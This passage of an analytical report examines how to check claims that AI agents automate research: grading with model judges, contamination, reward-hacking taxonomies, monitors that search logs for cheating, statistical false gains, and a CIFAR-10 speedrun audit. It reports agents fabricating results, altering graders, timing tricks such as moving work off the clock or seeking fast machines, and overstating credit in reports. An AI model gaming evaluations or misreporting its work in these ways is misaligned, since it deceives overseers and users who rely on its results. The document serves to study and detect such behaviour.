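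There is no horizon if the agent stays ahead of people at every budget, because the lines never cross. The method also needs a score that improves fairly steadily with effort, which rules out most open questions. Even in the speedrun, the score doesn't show which improvements deserve credit. The maintainer judged that only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping, but METR's main figures count both speed-ups in full.

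### Who grades

When no program can compute the score, someone has to decide whether each part of an attempt is good enough. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to grade each one for about $66. They tested this judge by grading attempts at five papers by hand and comparing the decisions on each leaf. The judge agreed with the human graders 83% of the time, compared with 48% for random guessing.

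The judge's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. So it was least reliable on code, where the agents earned most of their points.

Judging errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a judge gets 17% of leaves wrong, whether or not the attempt meets the requirement. If an attempt really meets a share *s* of equally weighted leaves, its expected score is

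0.83*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*) = 0.17 + 0.66*s*.

An attempt that meets 5% of the requirements would then score about 20%. PaperBench's judge can't have inflated the scores of poor attempts that much, because four models scored 6% or less. But a judge with 83% accuracy can still have a large bias if most of its errors go in the same direction.

Replica's judge had the broader task of grading a whole replication. Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 experts, who had doctorates or were working towards one. The judge agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other, though neither rate was high. During training, the team averaged three gradings of each run, which reduces random variation but can't remove a bias that all three share.

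Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge research that nobody has done yet. In their benchmark, TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the team kept only the strong preferences. The team estimates that an experienced researcher would match the resulting labels on 77% of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them on 60%.

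| Test | What the judge decides | Model agrees with people | People agree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Whether an attempt meets one requirement | 83% | not measured | 48% |
| Replica | Which of two replications is better | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| TASTE | Which of two proposals is better | 60% | 77% (estimated) | 50% |

The best model in *TASTE* scored 60% on 92 pairs, with a standard error of about five points, so it was only about two standard errors better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models have got worse, but there is no sign of improvement. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so the test may underrate what models could do with more time and tools.

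TASTE is about proposals, but grading an unfinished study requires a similar judgment about whether a line of work is promising. Baig and colleagues list evaluating research ideas as one of the hard-to-check skills that models would need to automate safety research. The three tests used very different material, and Falck and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the table can't show which judges are better. But the results are consistent with the plausible idea that models judge narrow, factual requirements better than overall quality.

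Model judges have also disagreed with human reviewers, and with each other, about whole papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which model reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another study they cite, the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to the human originals rose from 14% to 82% when a different model did the judging.

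Agents may also learn to tailor their work to the judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is one commentator's impression. Starace and colleagues say that PaperBench's judge still needs testing on submissions designed to fool it, so its 83% may not hold for an agent that tailors its work this way.

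### Does a high partial score mean the task is nearly done?

It is tempting to read a partial score as a progress bar. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent already meets most of a task's requirements.
2. Scores have risen with each generation of models.
3. The remaining requirements are much like the ones the agent already meets.
4. So a little more progress will complete the task.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is sometimes true. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task in 12% of attempts. If better models raise the 90% to 99%, the average partial score rises by only nine points, but the agent completes the task in 82% of attempts. In a case like this, a high partial score is a good sign that success is close.

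The premise is false for the shadow evaluations. Suppose a rubric had given equal weight to reviewing the literature, getting the software to work, running experiments, writing a complete paper and answering the research question. The agents did the first four, so they would have scored about 80%, but they made no substantial progress on the last, which was the purpose of the study. Better engineering would not have fixed this, because the agents failed through poor research judgment.

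PaperBench supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 barely changed its code score and raised its result score only from 0.0% to 1.4%. However, people also matched few of the results, so limits on time and hardware may explain some of o1's failure.

The pattern of failures helps distinguish an unreliable agent from one that lacks a necessary ability. If an agent fails at a different step in each run, it can do every step, but not reliably. If it fails at the same step every time, it probably can't do that step, and its success at the other steps is little help in predicting when it will be able to.

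Comparing weaker and stronger models also helps. In RECLAIM, the two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to rebuild a method without checking it against the paper, but no less likely to measure the wrong released file or model. As models improve, unchecked rebuilds may therefore decline sooner than measurements of the wrong file or model.

### When partial credit is informative

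Partial credit is most useful for comparing agents on a task that almost none of them can finish, because it can show which of the failed agents got further. A fair comparison needs several runs of each agent, all with the same rubric, budget and judge. An o3-mini agent scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same PaperBench paper, so a single run could have made it look excellent or poor.

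It can also show where agents get stuck, if the report scores each part separately. Readers can locate the problem from PaperBench's breakdown by code, execution and results, but not from its overall score of 21.0%.

Partial work may still be useful. A researcher who receives correct code for a paper's method can fix the crash and run the experiments, which may save days. A score of 60% for code alone may be a fair measure of that help, but an agent that needs a person to finish the job has not done it autonomously.

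## How an apparent success can be false

An agent may appear to have finished a research task when it has not. The answer may have been in its training data, the agent may have tampered with the score, or the gain may be due to luck. People can also make a result look better than it is by comparing it with a weak baseline, not disclosing help they gave the agent, or publishing only the best run. The write-up may also contain stronger claims than the experiments support.

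### Contamination

Contamination means that the answer or the test data has reached the agent, for example through its model's training. METR ran into this while preparing its July 2026 test on the NanoGPT speedrun, when it first started agents from record 12, from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its log that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and began with a technique that people had introduced two records later. When METR asked, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could both name later records. The GPT-5.5 agent never mentioned remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled three later records, and METR could not tell whether it had remembered or rediscovered them.

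METR set these runs aside and started again from record 78. It also asked each model about later records, and none knew any. Naming a later record would have shown contamination, but a model may have absorbed the idea behind a record it can't name. METR notes in its April analysis that even starting from the latest record doesn't rule out indirect contamination, because relevant techniques may be in published papers. People learn from papers too, so this matters mainly when someone claims that the agent invented a technique.

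An agent can also look up the answer during the run instead of working it out. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), this was possible on all four agent benchmarks used to test its two language models. Either the task files still contained the software's version history, or agents could find reference solutions on the web. The developers deleted the history before testing and then searched the runs for signs of cheating. Evaluators can also block web access or record every page an agent opens.

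Test data can leak into an agent's training data even if no test question appears there word for word. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial tasks to find out what agents do with the resulting shortcut. In one task, the agent predicts a number *y* for each record, and many records come from the same person. The number follows

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x is a list of 50 measurements, βᵀx is a weighted sum of them that an honest method can learn, and b is an offset that is fixed for each person but unrelated to the measurements. The same people appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can work out b by averaging a person's known values. This does not help on a hidden test set, which contains only new people.

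AI judges classified 57% of all runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and 82.5% of the runs on this task. A rule warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60% to 54%. It is debatable whether the runs flagged without the rule were reward hacking, because their prompt asked only for a high public score, and looking up a person's earlier values is sensible if the model will later be used on the same people. The shortcuts are harder to excuse in the runs where the rule warned against them.

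Evaluators can expose this kind of leak by scoring the result on data that shares no sources with the training data. In another of the tasks, the correct answers were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn. On that task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 points from the public test to the hidden test in the runs the judges flagged, and by half a point in the other runs.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, sort the cases they found in research runs into eight types:

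- Fabrication. The agent writes a results file for an experiment that never ran.
- Altering the grader. It changes the scoring code, for instance to count the best random seed instead of the average.
- Using held-out data. It trains on the test set or uses it to choose between models.
- Omission. It leaves out unfavourable results, or reports its best saved model when the rules require the final one.
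- Substitution. It swaps the required data or model for an easier one.
- Skipping the work. It submits recycled results as a new method.
- Overfitting. It uses known properties of the test set, such as how many answers fall into each category.
- Exploiting the measurement. In a test of how fast a system answers requests, it returns meaningless text.

Reward hacking is hard to find in a long log. Li and colleagues collected 169 logs that contained it. The median log had 264 commands, and the median number of commands at fault was one. The best monitor they tried, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the commands at fault on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were actually at fault. A language model had inserted the hack in 128 of the logs, so the results may differ for hacks that agents devise themselves. Every log contained reward hacking, so the study doesn't show how often a monitor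 would wrongly flag a log without any.

Preventing cheating is more dependable than looking for it in logs. After seeing agents cheat on early versions of its speedrun task, METR split the code so that agents could edit only one file. A protected program timed the run, checked that the model started untrained, and calculated the loss.

Estimates of how common reward hacking is vary widely. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) left the test files where agents could open them, but told the agents not to use those files to develop their methods. In tasks with a scoring program, their detector flagged 48% of runs for exploiting the test data or the program. Li and colleagues, however, found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited it. The two teams used different tasks and mostly different models. Behavior can also vary between runs of the same agent, and the agents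 that broke PostTrainBench's rules did so only in some runs. An average rate from one set of tasks is therefore little help in judging a particular success, and someone has to check the run itself.

### Gains within random variation

Suppose a training method produces models with an average accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation between runs of σ = 0.5 points. An agent tries 200 changes that do nothing, trains one model with each, and keeps the change with the highest score.

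If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single score falls below 70 + *z*σ with probability Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All 200 scores fall below it with probability Φ(*z*)²⁰⁰. This equals one half when

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.9965, which gives z ≈ 2.70.

Half the time, the best of the 200 useless changes will appear to add at least 2.70 × 0.5 ≈ 1.35 points. If the agent reports only that change, the result looks convincing, because the old method would score that high in only about one run in 290.

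The next table gives the average size of the largest false gain. This average grows in proportion to the spread between runs but only slowly with the number of changes tried.

| Useless changes tried | Best gain in standard deviations | If σ = 0.2 points | If σ = 0.5 points | If σ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

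Rerunning the winning change with ten new seeds removes the false gain. The new scores will average about 70%, because the first score was high only by chance. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √10 ≈ 0.16 points, so 95% of the time it will be within about 0.3 points of 70%. This average has to leave out the original score, because averaging a lucky gain of 1.4 points with even three new runs would still leave a false gain of about 0.35 points.

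Even when each change is measured several times, the best result still tends to overstate the improvement. With eight runs per change, the standard deviation of each average falls to 0.18 points, but the best of 200 averages will still be about half a point too high. The chosen change therefore needs new runs after the choice. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent whose software enforces this check. The agent's best result counts only if a rerun with fresh seeds beats the baseline by at least twice the variation between seeds.

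Small real gains take many runs to confirm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates the number for a kind of training with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. These numbers fit the standard formula

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / gain)²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

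The error bar in a report may leave out the variation between training runs. Many error bars cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as that uncertainty.

Prime Intellect used a strict rule in its August speedrun test because agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times on fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect puts the chance of a single claim passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. If an agent made 100 claims that could pass only by luck, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed. Because the seeds were fixed,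 an outsider who reruns a record should use different ones.

### Weak baselines, hidden help and missing runs

How much an agent appears to have improved on earlier work depends on the baseline. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a very fast way to train an image classifier. A later version of Jordan's code took 2.59 seconds, and the company Hiverge then reached 1.98. An agent whose method took 2.0 seconds would have cut the time by 39% compared with Jordan's paper and by 23% compared with his later code, but its method would be slower than Hiverge's. A reader can check for a weak baseline by looking up the best result available when the agent started, and by asking whether anyone tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the agent tuned its own method.

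Human baselines can be weak in other ways. In Anthropic's alignment study, for example, the human researchers couldn't see their scores and revise their work. A report should therefore state how much time, which processors and what feedback the humans and the AI system each had.

Undisclosed human help can account for much of a result. Li and colleagues asked an agent to build a difficult test of whether other agents can judge if authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. When a person described the purpose in one sentence, the agent built a fairly easy test, on which the model Muse Spark 1.1 scored 84 out of 100. When a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, Muse Spark scored 44 on the resulting test. If a report on the second test left out the specification, readers would credit the agent with work that a person did. Each test came from a single run,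 but models that the agent had not tested against also scored much lower on the second test. Reviewers can detect such help by reading every message and file that people gave the agent, including those from before the run.

Publishing only the best run hides how often the agent fails, as does announcing one accepted paper without mentioning the rejections. Whether this misleads depends on the claim. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) deliberately reports best runs because its goal is to find new ideas for scientific problems, and one good run is enough to supply an idea. The paper also reports repeats of some experiments, in which gains from engineering mostly reappeared. On one problem, though, the gain depended on a less obvious idea, which the agent found in only two of four runs.

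Picking the best program also makes the idea behind it look better than it is. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write new programs for ideas that had already produced a winning program. The winning programs scored about 0.4 points higher than the new ones, so part of their success came from the particular code rather than the idea. One of the 31 tasks strongly influenced some of these results, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

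### Write-ups that go beyond the logs

A report can misdescribe a real result. InnovationEval's agents, for example, barely mentioned the reruns that had raised their scores. In RIDAR, misreported work and inflated contributions made up 58% of the problems that the detector found. It found at least one problem in 299 of 300 runs and an average of 13 per run, but many of these may be minor. In a separate test, about 13% of the detector's findings matched nothing that human experts had found.

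Reviewers who see only the paper miss many problems. In *MLReplicate* (2026), six AI systems wrote 45 papers, and experts found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of those that an automated reviewer had accepted. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell if data had leaked and if the system had reported only its best results. With the paper alone, the model's accuracy was 46% for data leakage and 54% for selective reporting, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy was 80% and 70%.

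The basic check is to trace each number to the command that produced it, as in RECLAIM. Comparing the paper with the agent's original plan also helps. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues found that the experiments in 24% of the 117 papers departed from the plan or from the paper's own description, for instance by leaving out a planned comparison.

### An example: the CIFAR-10 speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants use one A100 graphics processor to train a network, as fast as possible, to classify 94% of the test images correctly. In July 2026, a group of evaluators set this task for agents running on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had five runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. The agents could score many versions of their code, and the best-scoring version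 counted.

The Fable agents started from Hiverge's record of 1.98 seconds. The evaluators treated this as the human record, but it may not be purely human work. Hiverge develops an AI research agent, which METR lists among those credited in the NanoGPT speedrun. The other two models could not improve on Hiverge's record, so the evaluators started them from Jordan's older code.

A Fable agent got the best valid result, 1.828 seconds, which is 7.6% less than Hiverge's 1.978. Its main idea was to train first on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and finally on the full 32 × 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full-size ones, so the early steps take less time, which more than makes up for a slightly longer schedule. Four of the five Fable runs used some form of this technique, called progressive resizing.

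Agents running on the other two models also thought of resizing but never tried it. One Opus agent wrongly believed Jordan's code already did it. According to the scoring tool, both models cut their initial time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. The evaluators had lengthened that schedule beforehand to make sure the starting code would reach 94%, so some of the gain came from undoing that change.

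All three models also gamed the specification, and Fable did so the most. Its agents used three main methods:

- Moving work off the clock. The agent prepared the altered copies of the training images before the timing began.
- Looking for fast computers. The agent resubmitted its code in the hope of landing on a faster machine. One run did this for about 60 rounds.
- Cooling the processor. The agent waited for a minute before the clock started, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

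To separate these tricks from real improvements, the evaluators audited the runs afterwards and timed the solutions again. They counted every solution's preparation time, used one class of machine, and averaged over many machines. They ran the best solution 200 times, whereas the agents' own scores came from 4 to 16 measurements. The table shows the results that could have been reported for the best run under looser rules.

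| What counts | Time | Gain over Hiverge |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge's code | 1.978 s | – |
| Valid changes only | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Also moving preparation off the clock | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
| Also picking fast machines | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

About 40% of the largest possible claim would therefore have been false. The valid part, 150 milliseconds, is much too large to be luck, because measurements in one batch differed by only about 30 milliseconds.

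The evaluators could not have relied on the agents to point out the tricks. In their logs, the Fable agents called changes to the algorithm "genuine" and the search for fast machines a "lottery", so they evidently saw a difference. But one agent listed preparing images early among its main techniques, so it apparently thought this trick was fair. The trick saved more time than picking fast machines did.

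Much of the gaming began just after the agent received an automatic message to keep improving its solution. One agent had declared its work complete with half of its tokens left, but after the message it started looking into cooling the processor. Such messages prevent agents from giving up early, but they may also push an agent that has run out of ideas towards tricks.

The Fable agent that had not discovered resizing made almost no progress, but in its final report it claimed to have cut the time from a 12-second baseline to 1.88 seconds. Its starting code had taken about 2.17 seconds on the scoring tool, and the agent took credit for components that were already in that code.

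Progressive resizing was new to the CIFAR-10 speedrun but not to the field. It is common in speedruns on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and MosaicML's *Progressive Image Resizing* mentions using it on CIFAR-10. So the agent made a known technique work in a heavily optimised program, which is also how people set many of the NanoGPT records.

### How an outsider can check a claim

Outsiders can do some of this checking quickly. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* is a one-week course project that tested METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 often cheats on a training task. A model judge found reward hacking in all ten runs, and in three out of ten after a change to the instructions.

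How much checking is necessary depends on the claim. Rerunning a training script can show that it is faster. To show that an agent wrote it without help, someone needs the logs, and to show that the agent did better than a person could, someone needs a person's result. A full check has eight steps:

1. State the claim exactly. Write down the task, the starting point, the score, the model, the budget and the number of successes and attempts. This takes an hour or so. If the announcement is too vague for this, there is nothing to test yet, and the claim should count as a report that something happened and no more.

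2. Obtain the code and logs. Downloading them is cheap, but reading them isn't. The logs that Li and colleagues collected had a median length of about a million characters, which would take a person roughly 12 hours to read. A model can search them faster but will miss things. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. *Infinity Machine* (2026) is a good model for a release, with the solutions, the program that verifies them, the agents' instructions and notebooks, and a list of every session with its cost. Without logs, an outsider may still be able to verify the finished product, but not how the agent made it.

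3. Rerun the result with new seeds. For the CIFAR-10 solution, 200 runs take about six minutes of training. Forty runs of a NanoGPT record take about eight processor-hours. For a large commercial model, one rerun may cost as much as the original training. If nobody can afford it, compare the gain with the known spread between runs and the number of changes tried. A gain no larger than chance would produce remains unproven.

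4. Test on data made after the model's training. The data has to be newer than both the agent's model and any model it trained. Writing a few hundred good test questions may take specialists days or weeks. In a contest, it can be enough to start from a record set after the agent's model finished training. If neither is possible, the result may still be useful, but the agent may have remembered it instead of working it out.

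5. Search for prior work. An expert may need a day, because the same idea can have different names in different fields. Finding an earlier version disproves a claim of invention, though not a claim of improvement. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, and without a proper search the most one can say is that the idea is new to the contest or benchmark.

6. Count all attempts. The count should include abandoned runs, other models and other tasks that the developer tried. A developer can supply it at almost no cost, but an outsider usually can't reconstruct it. Fresh seeds can show that a result is real even if the count is missing, but they can't show how often the agent succeeds. To estimate that without a count, someone has to run the agent again, which cost up to $10,000 per run in METR's test.

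7. List the interventions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends recording who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, resolved failures, chose the analysis and interpreted the result. With complete logs, this takes a few hours beyond reading them. Without them, the safe description is that people and an AI system produced the result together, as with the NanoGPT records that credit agents.

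8. Compare with a person who has equal resources. This is usually the most expensive step. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, three researchers working for two weeks would cost $36,000, plus computing. They should start from the same code and have the same processors and access to scores. Past human progress can serve as a rough substitute, as in METR's expenditure horizon. If there is no comparison at all, the agent may have completed the task, but nobody can say whether it did so better or more cheaply than a person would have.

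## Company statements that AI is doing their research

Statements about a company's whole research effort are much harder to check than claims about one task. A single task has a starting point, an end and often a score, and an outsider can rerun some tasks, such as a speedrun record. A research effort includes everything from repairing servers to deciding which model to train next, and no fixed test covers it all. Nobody can rerun six months of work at Anthropic without the AI to compare the results. The evidence is in internal records, and the company decides what to measure and publish.

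Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of their research AI does. A high figure may impress investors and customers. But the companies have also promised extra precautions once AI speeds up research enough, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

It is easy to confuse four quantities in these statements:

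- Code written: how much of the company's code an AI system produced.
- Tasks completed: how often the system finishes a job that somebody gives it.
- Research directed: how far the system chooses the questions, plans the experiments and decides which results to trust.
- Speed of progress: how much faster the company's models improve.

### Anthropic's figures

Most of the figures in this table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The last row comes from Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

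| Figure | What it counts | Who or what rated it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (May 2026) | Lines of code merged into production that Claude wrote | Attribution software | Whether the code was worth writing |
| 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | A count of lines | Quality, and work other than code |
| 4 times (March 2026) | Output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 130 research staff (median answer) | Any check on the estimates |
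| 76% (May 2026) | Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | A Claude model | Work that staff didn't give to Claude |
| 64% (April 2026) | How often Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher | A Claude model that saw how the session ended | Moments when the researcher chose well |
| 26% (August 2026) | AI research and development work that Claude led, under human supervision | Anthropic's own models | How much each piece of work mattered |

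The 80% figure probably understates how much of the code Claude wrote. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and 20% of it isn't Claude's, that 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing more code now than they did then. Anthropic says that its software misses some of Claude's code and that the 20% includes code generated by other programs. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

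The eightfold rise is a poor measure of productivity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the real gain. The baseline also varies. The introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025, but the detailed passage compares it with 2024, before output began to climb.

Anthropic also thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than the fourfold increase its staff estimated. In METR's survey on AI use, published in May 2026, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

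The success rate in open-ended sessions was about 26% six months earlier. A session counted as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Staff choose which jobs to give Claude, so the rate can change because the jobs change. A Claude judge may miss mistakes that the Claude agent missed.

The test of next steps comes closest to measuring research judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude what to do next. In a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If *q* is the share of all decisions that are detours, Claude's suggestion would be better in

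0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of cases. This reaches one half only when *q* is about 68%, so Claude would match these researchers overall only if they went wrong about two times in three.

The 26% figure sounds most like AI doing the research, and Anthropic says it was under 1% in February. But Claude can lead work that people choose and check, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude sets the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research. It also depends on how the raters divide and weight the work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 projects but most of those 26 are small, its share might be 26% by number of projects and 5% by computing power used. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if the raters applied the same standard in both months.

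### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's best-known claim is about one job, GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of Luna. Two broader statements are about the future. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Neither statement measures how much of OpenAI's research AI does now.

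Chan and colleagues cite the earnings call of Google's parent company for the last quarter of 2025, which said that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. We can't use this to rank Google behind Anthropic, because the figure is several months older than Anthropic's 80% and covers a company that writes a lot of software unrelated to AI research.

### How AI can write 90% of the code with little speed-up

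Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a study: 30 writing code and 70 choosing the experiment, waiting for models to train and interpreting the results. An agent then takes over 90% of the code, but the researcher still spends 10 hours writing the rest, instructing the agent and checking its work. The study now takes 80 hours, so research goes 100 / 80 = 1.25 times as fast.

In general, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

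1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers. With *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 3, it gives 1.25. Even if the code took no time at all, the study would go only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic has met the same problem, since people reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

A large speed-up on one technical job can also mislead. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that neither number is a real-world gain in training speed.

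The 100-hour example doesn't explain how engineers could merge eight times as much code. If every study needed the same amount of code, a researcher who finished studies 1.25 times as fast would produce 1.25 times as much. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, applied this kind of limit to the eightfold figure. If people had spent half their time coding and every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Engineers must therefore be producing more code per project. Some of the extra code may replace other work, for instance when engineers test an idea instead of debating it, and some may have little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post that AI makes it easy to generate low-value code, and guesses that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive.

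Even when AI makes staff faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI helped staff roughly ten times as much as it did at the time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times faster, and disagrees. It guesses that about 5 times would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8 times. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already bring progress close to double speed. Nobody has measured well how much progress speeds up when staff work faster, so the same staff survey can be read as reassuring or alarming.

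Anthropic also answers the objection that people still make the most important decisions. It argues that most progress in AI is incremental and limited by how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. If so, automating the routine work would speed up progress a good deal even if Claude never acquired good research judgment. The argument is plausible for work like the speedruns, but less convincing for open questions like those in the shadow evaluations.

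### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules about which precautions it will take when its models reach certain abilities. Chan and colleagues give the thresholds for AI research as they stood in early 2026:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to fitting two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for self-improvement. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.
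- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

Anthropic's threshold measures the speed of progress, OpenAI's measures the help that researchers receive, and Google DeepMind's measures what a model could do. A company could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's if every researcher had an excellent assistant without its progress doubling in speed. The Luna job is consistent with OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol as below "High", because it was one successful job and the threshold concerns help for every researcher.

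A company normally announces its decision in the new model's system card. Anthropic has used both tests and staff surveys. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked staff whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. The tests became less useful as scores approached the maximum, because they couldn't show how much further a model's abilities went. A reader made this point about one Claude system card in a complaint that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong. The model scored close to the maximum on all the card's AI research tests, and its heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. The reader thought this left very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

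Companies rely on surveys and judgment when tests can't settle whether AI is doing their research, and METR has criticised both. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that too few people had answered the survey, that the questions were too coarse, and that their framing may have affected the answers. It also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

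Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the company close to its threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

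METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying it looks as if Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

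### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside review of a company's claims so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

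Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it. The later line was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

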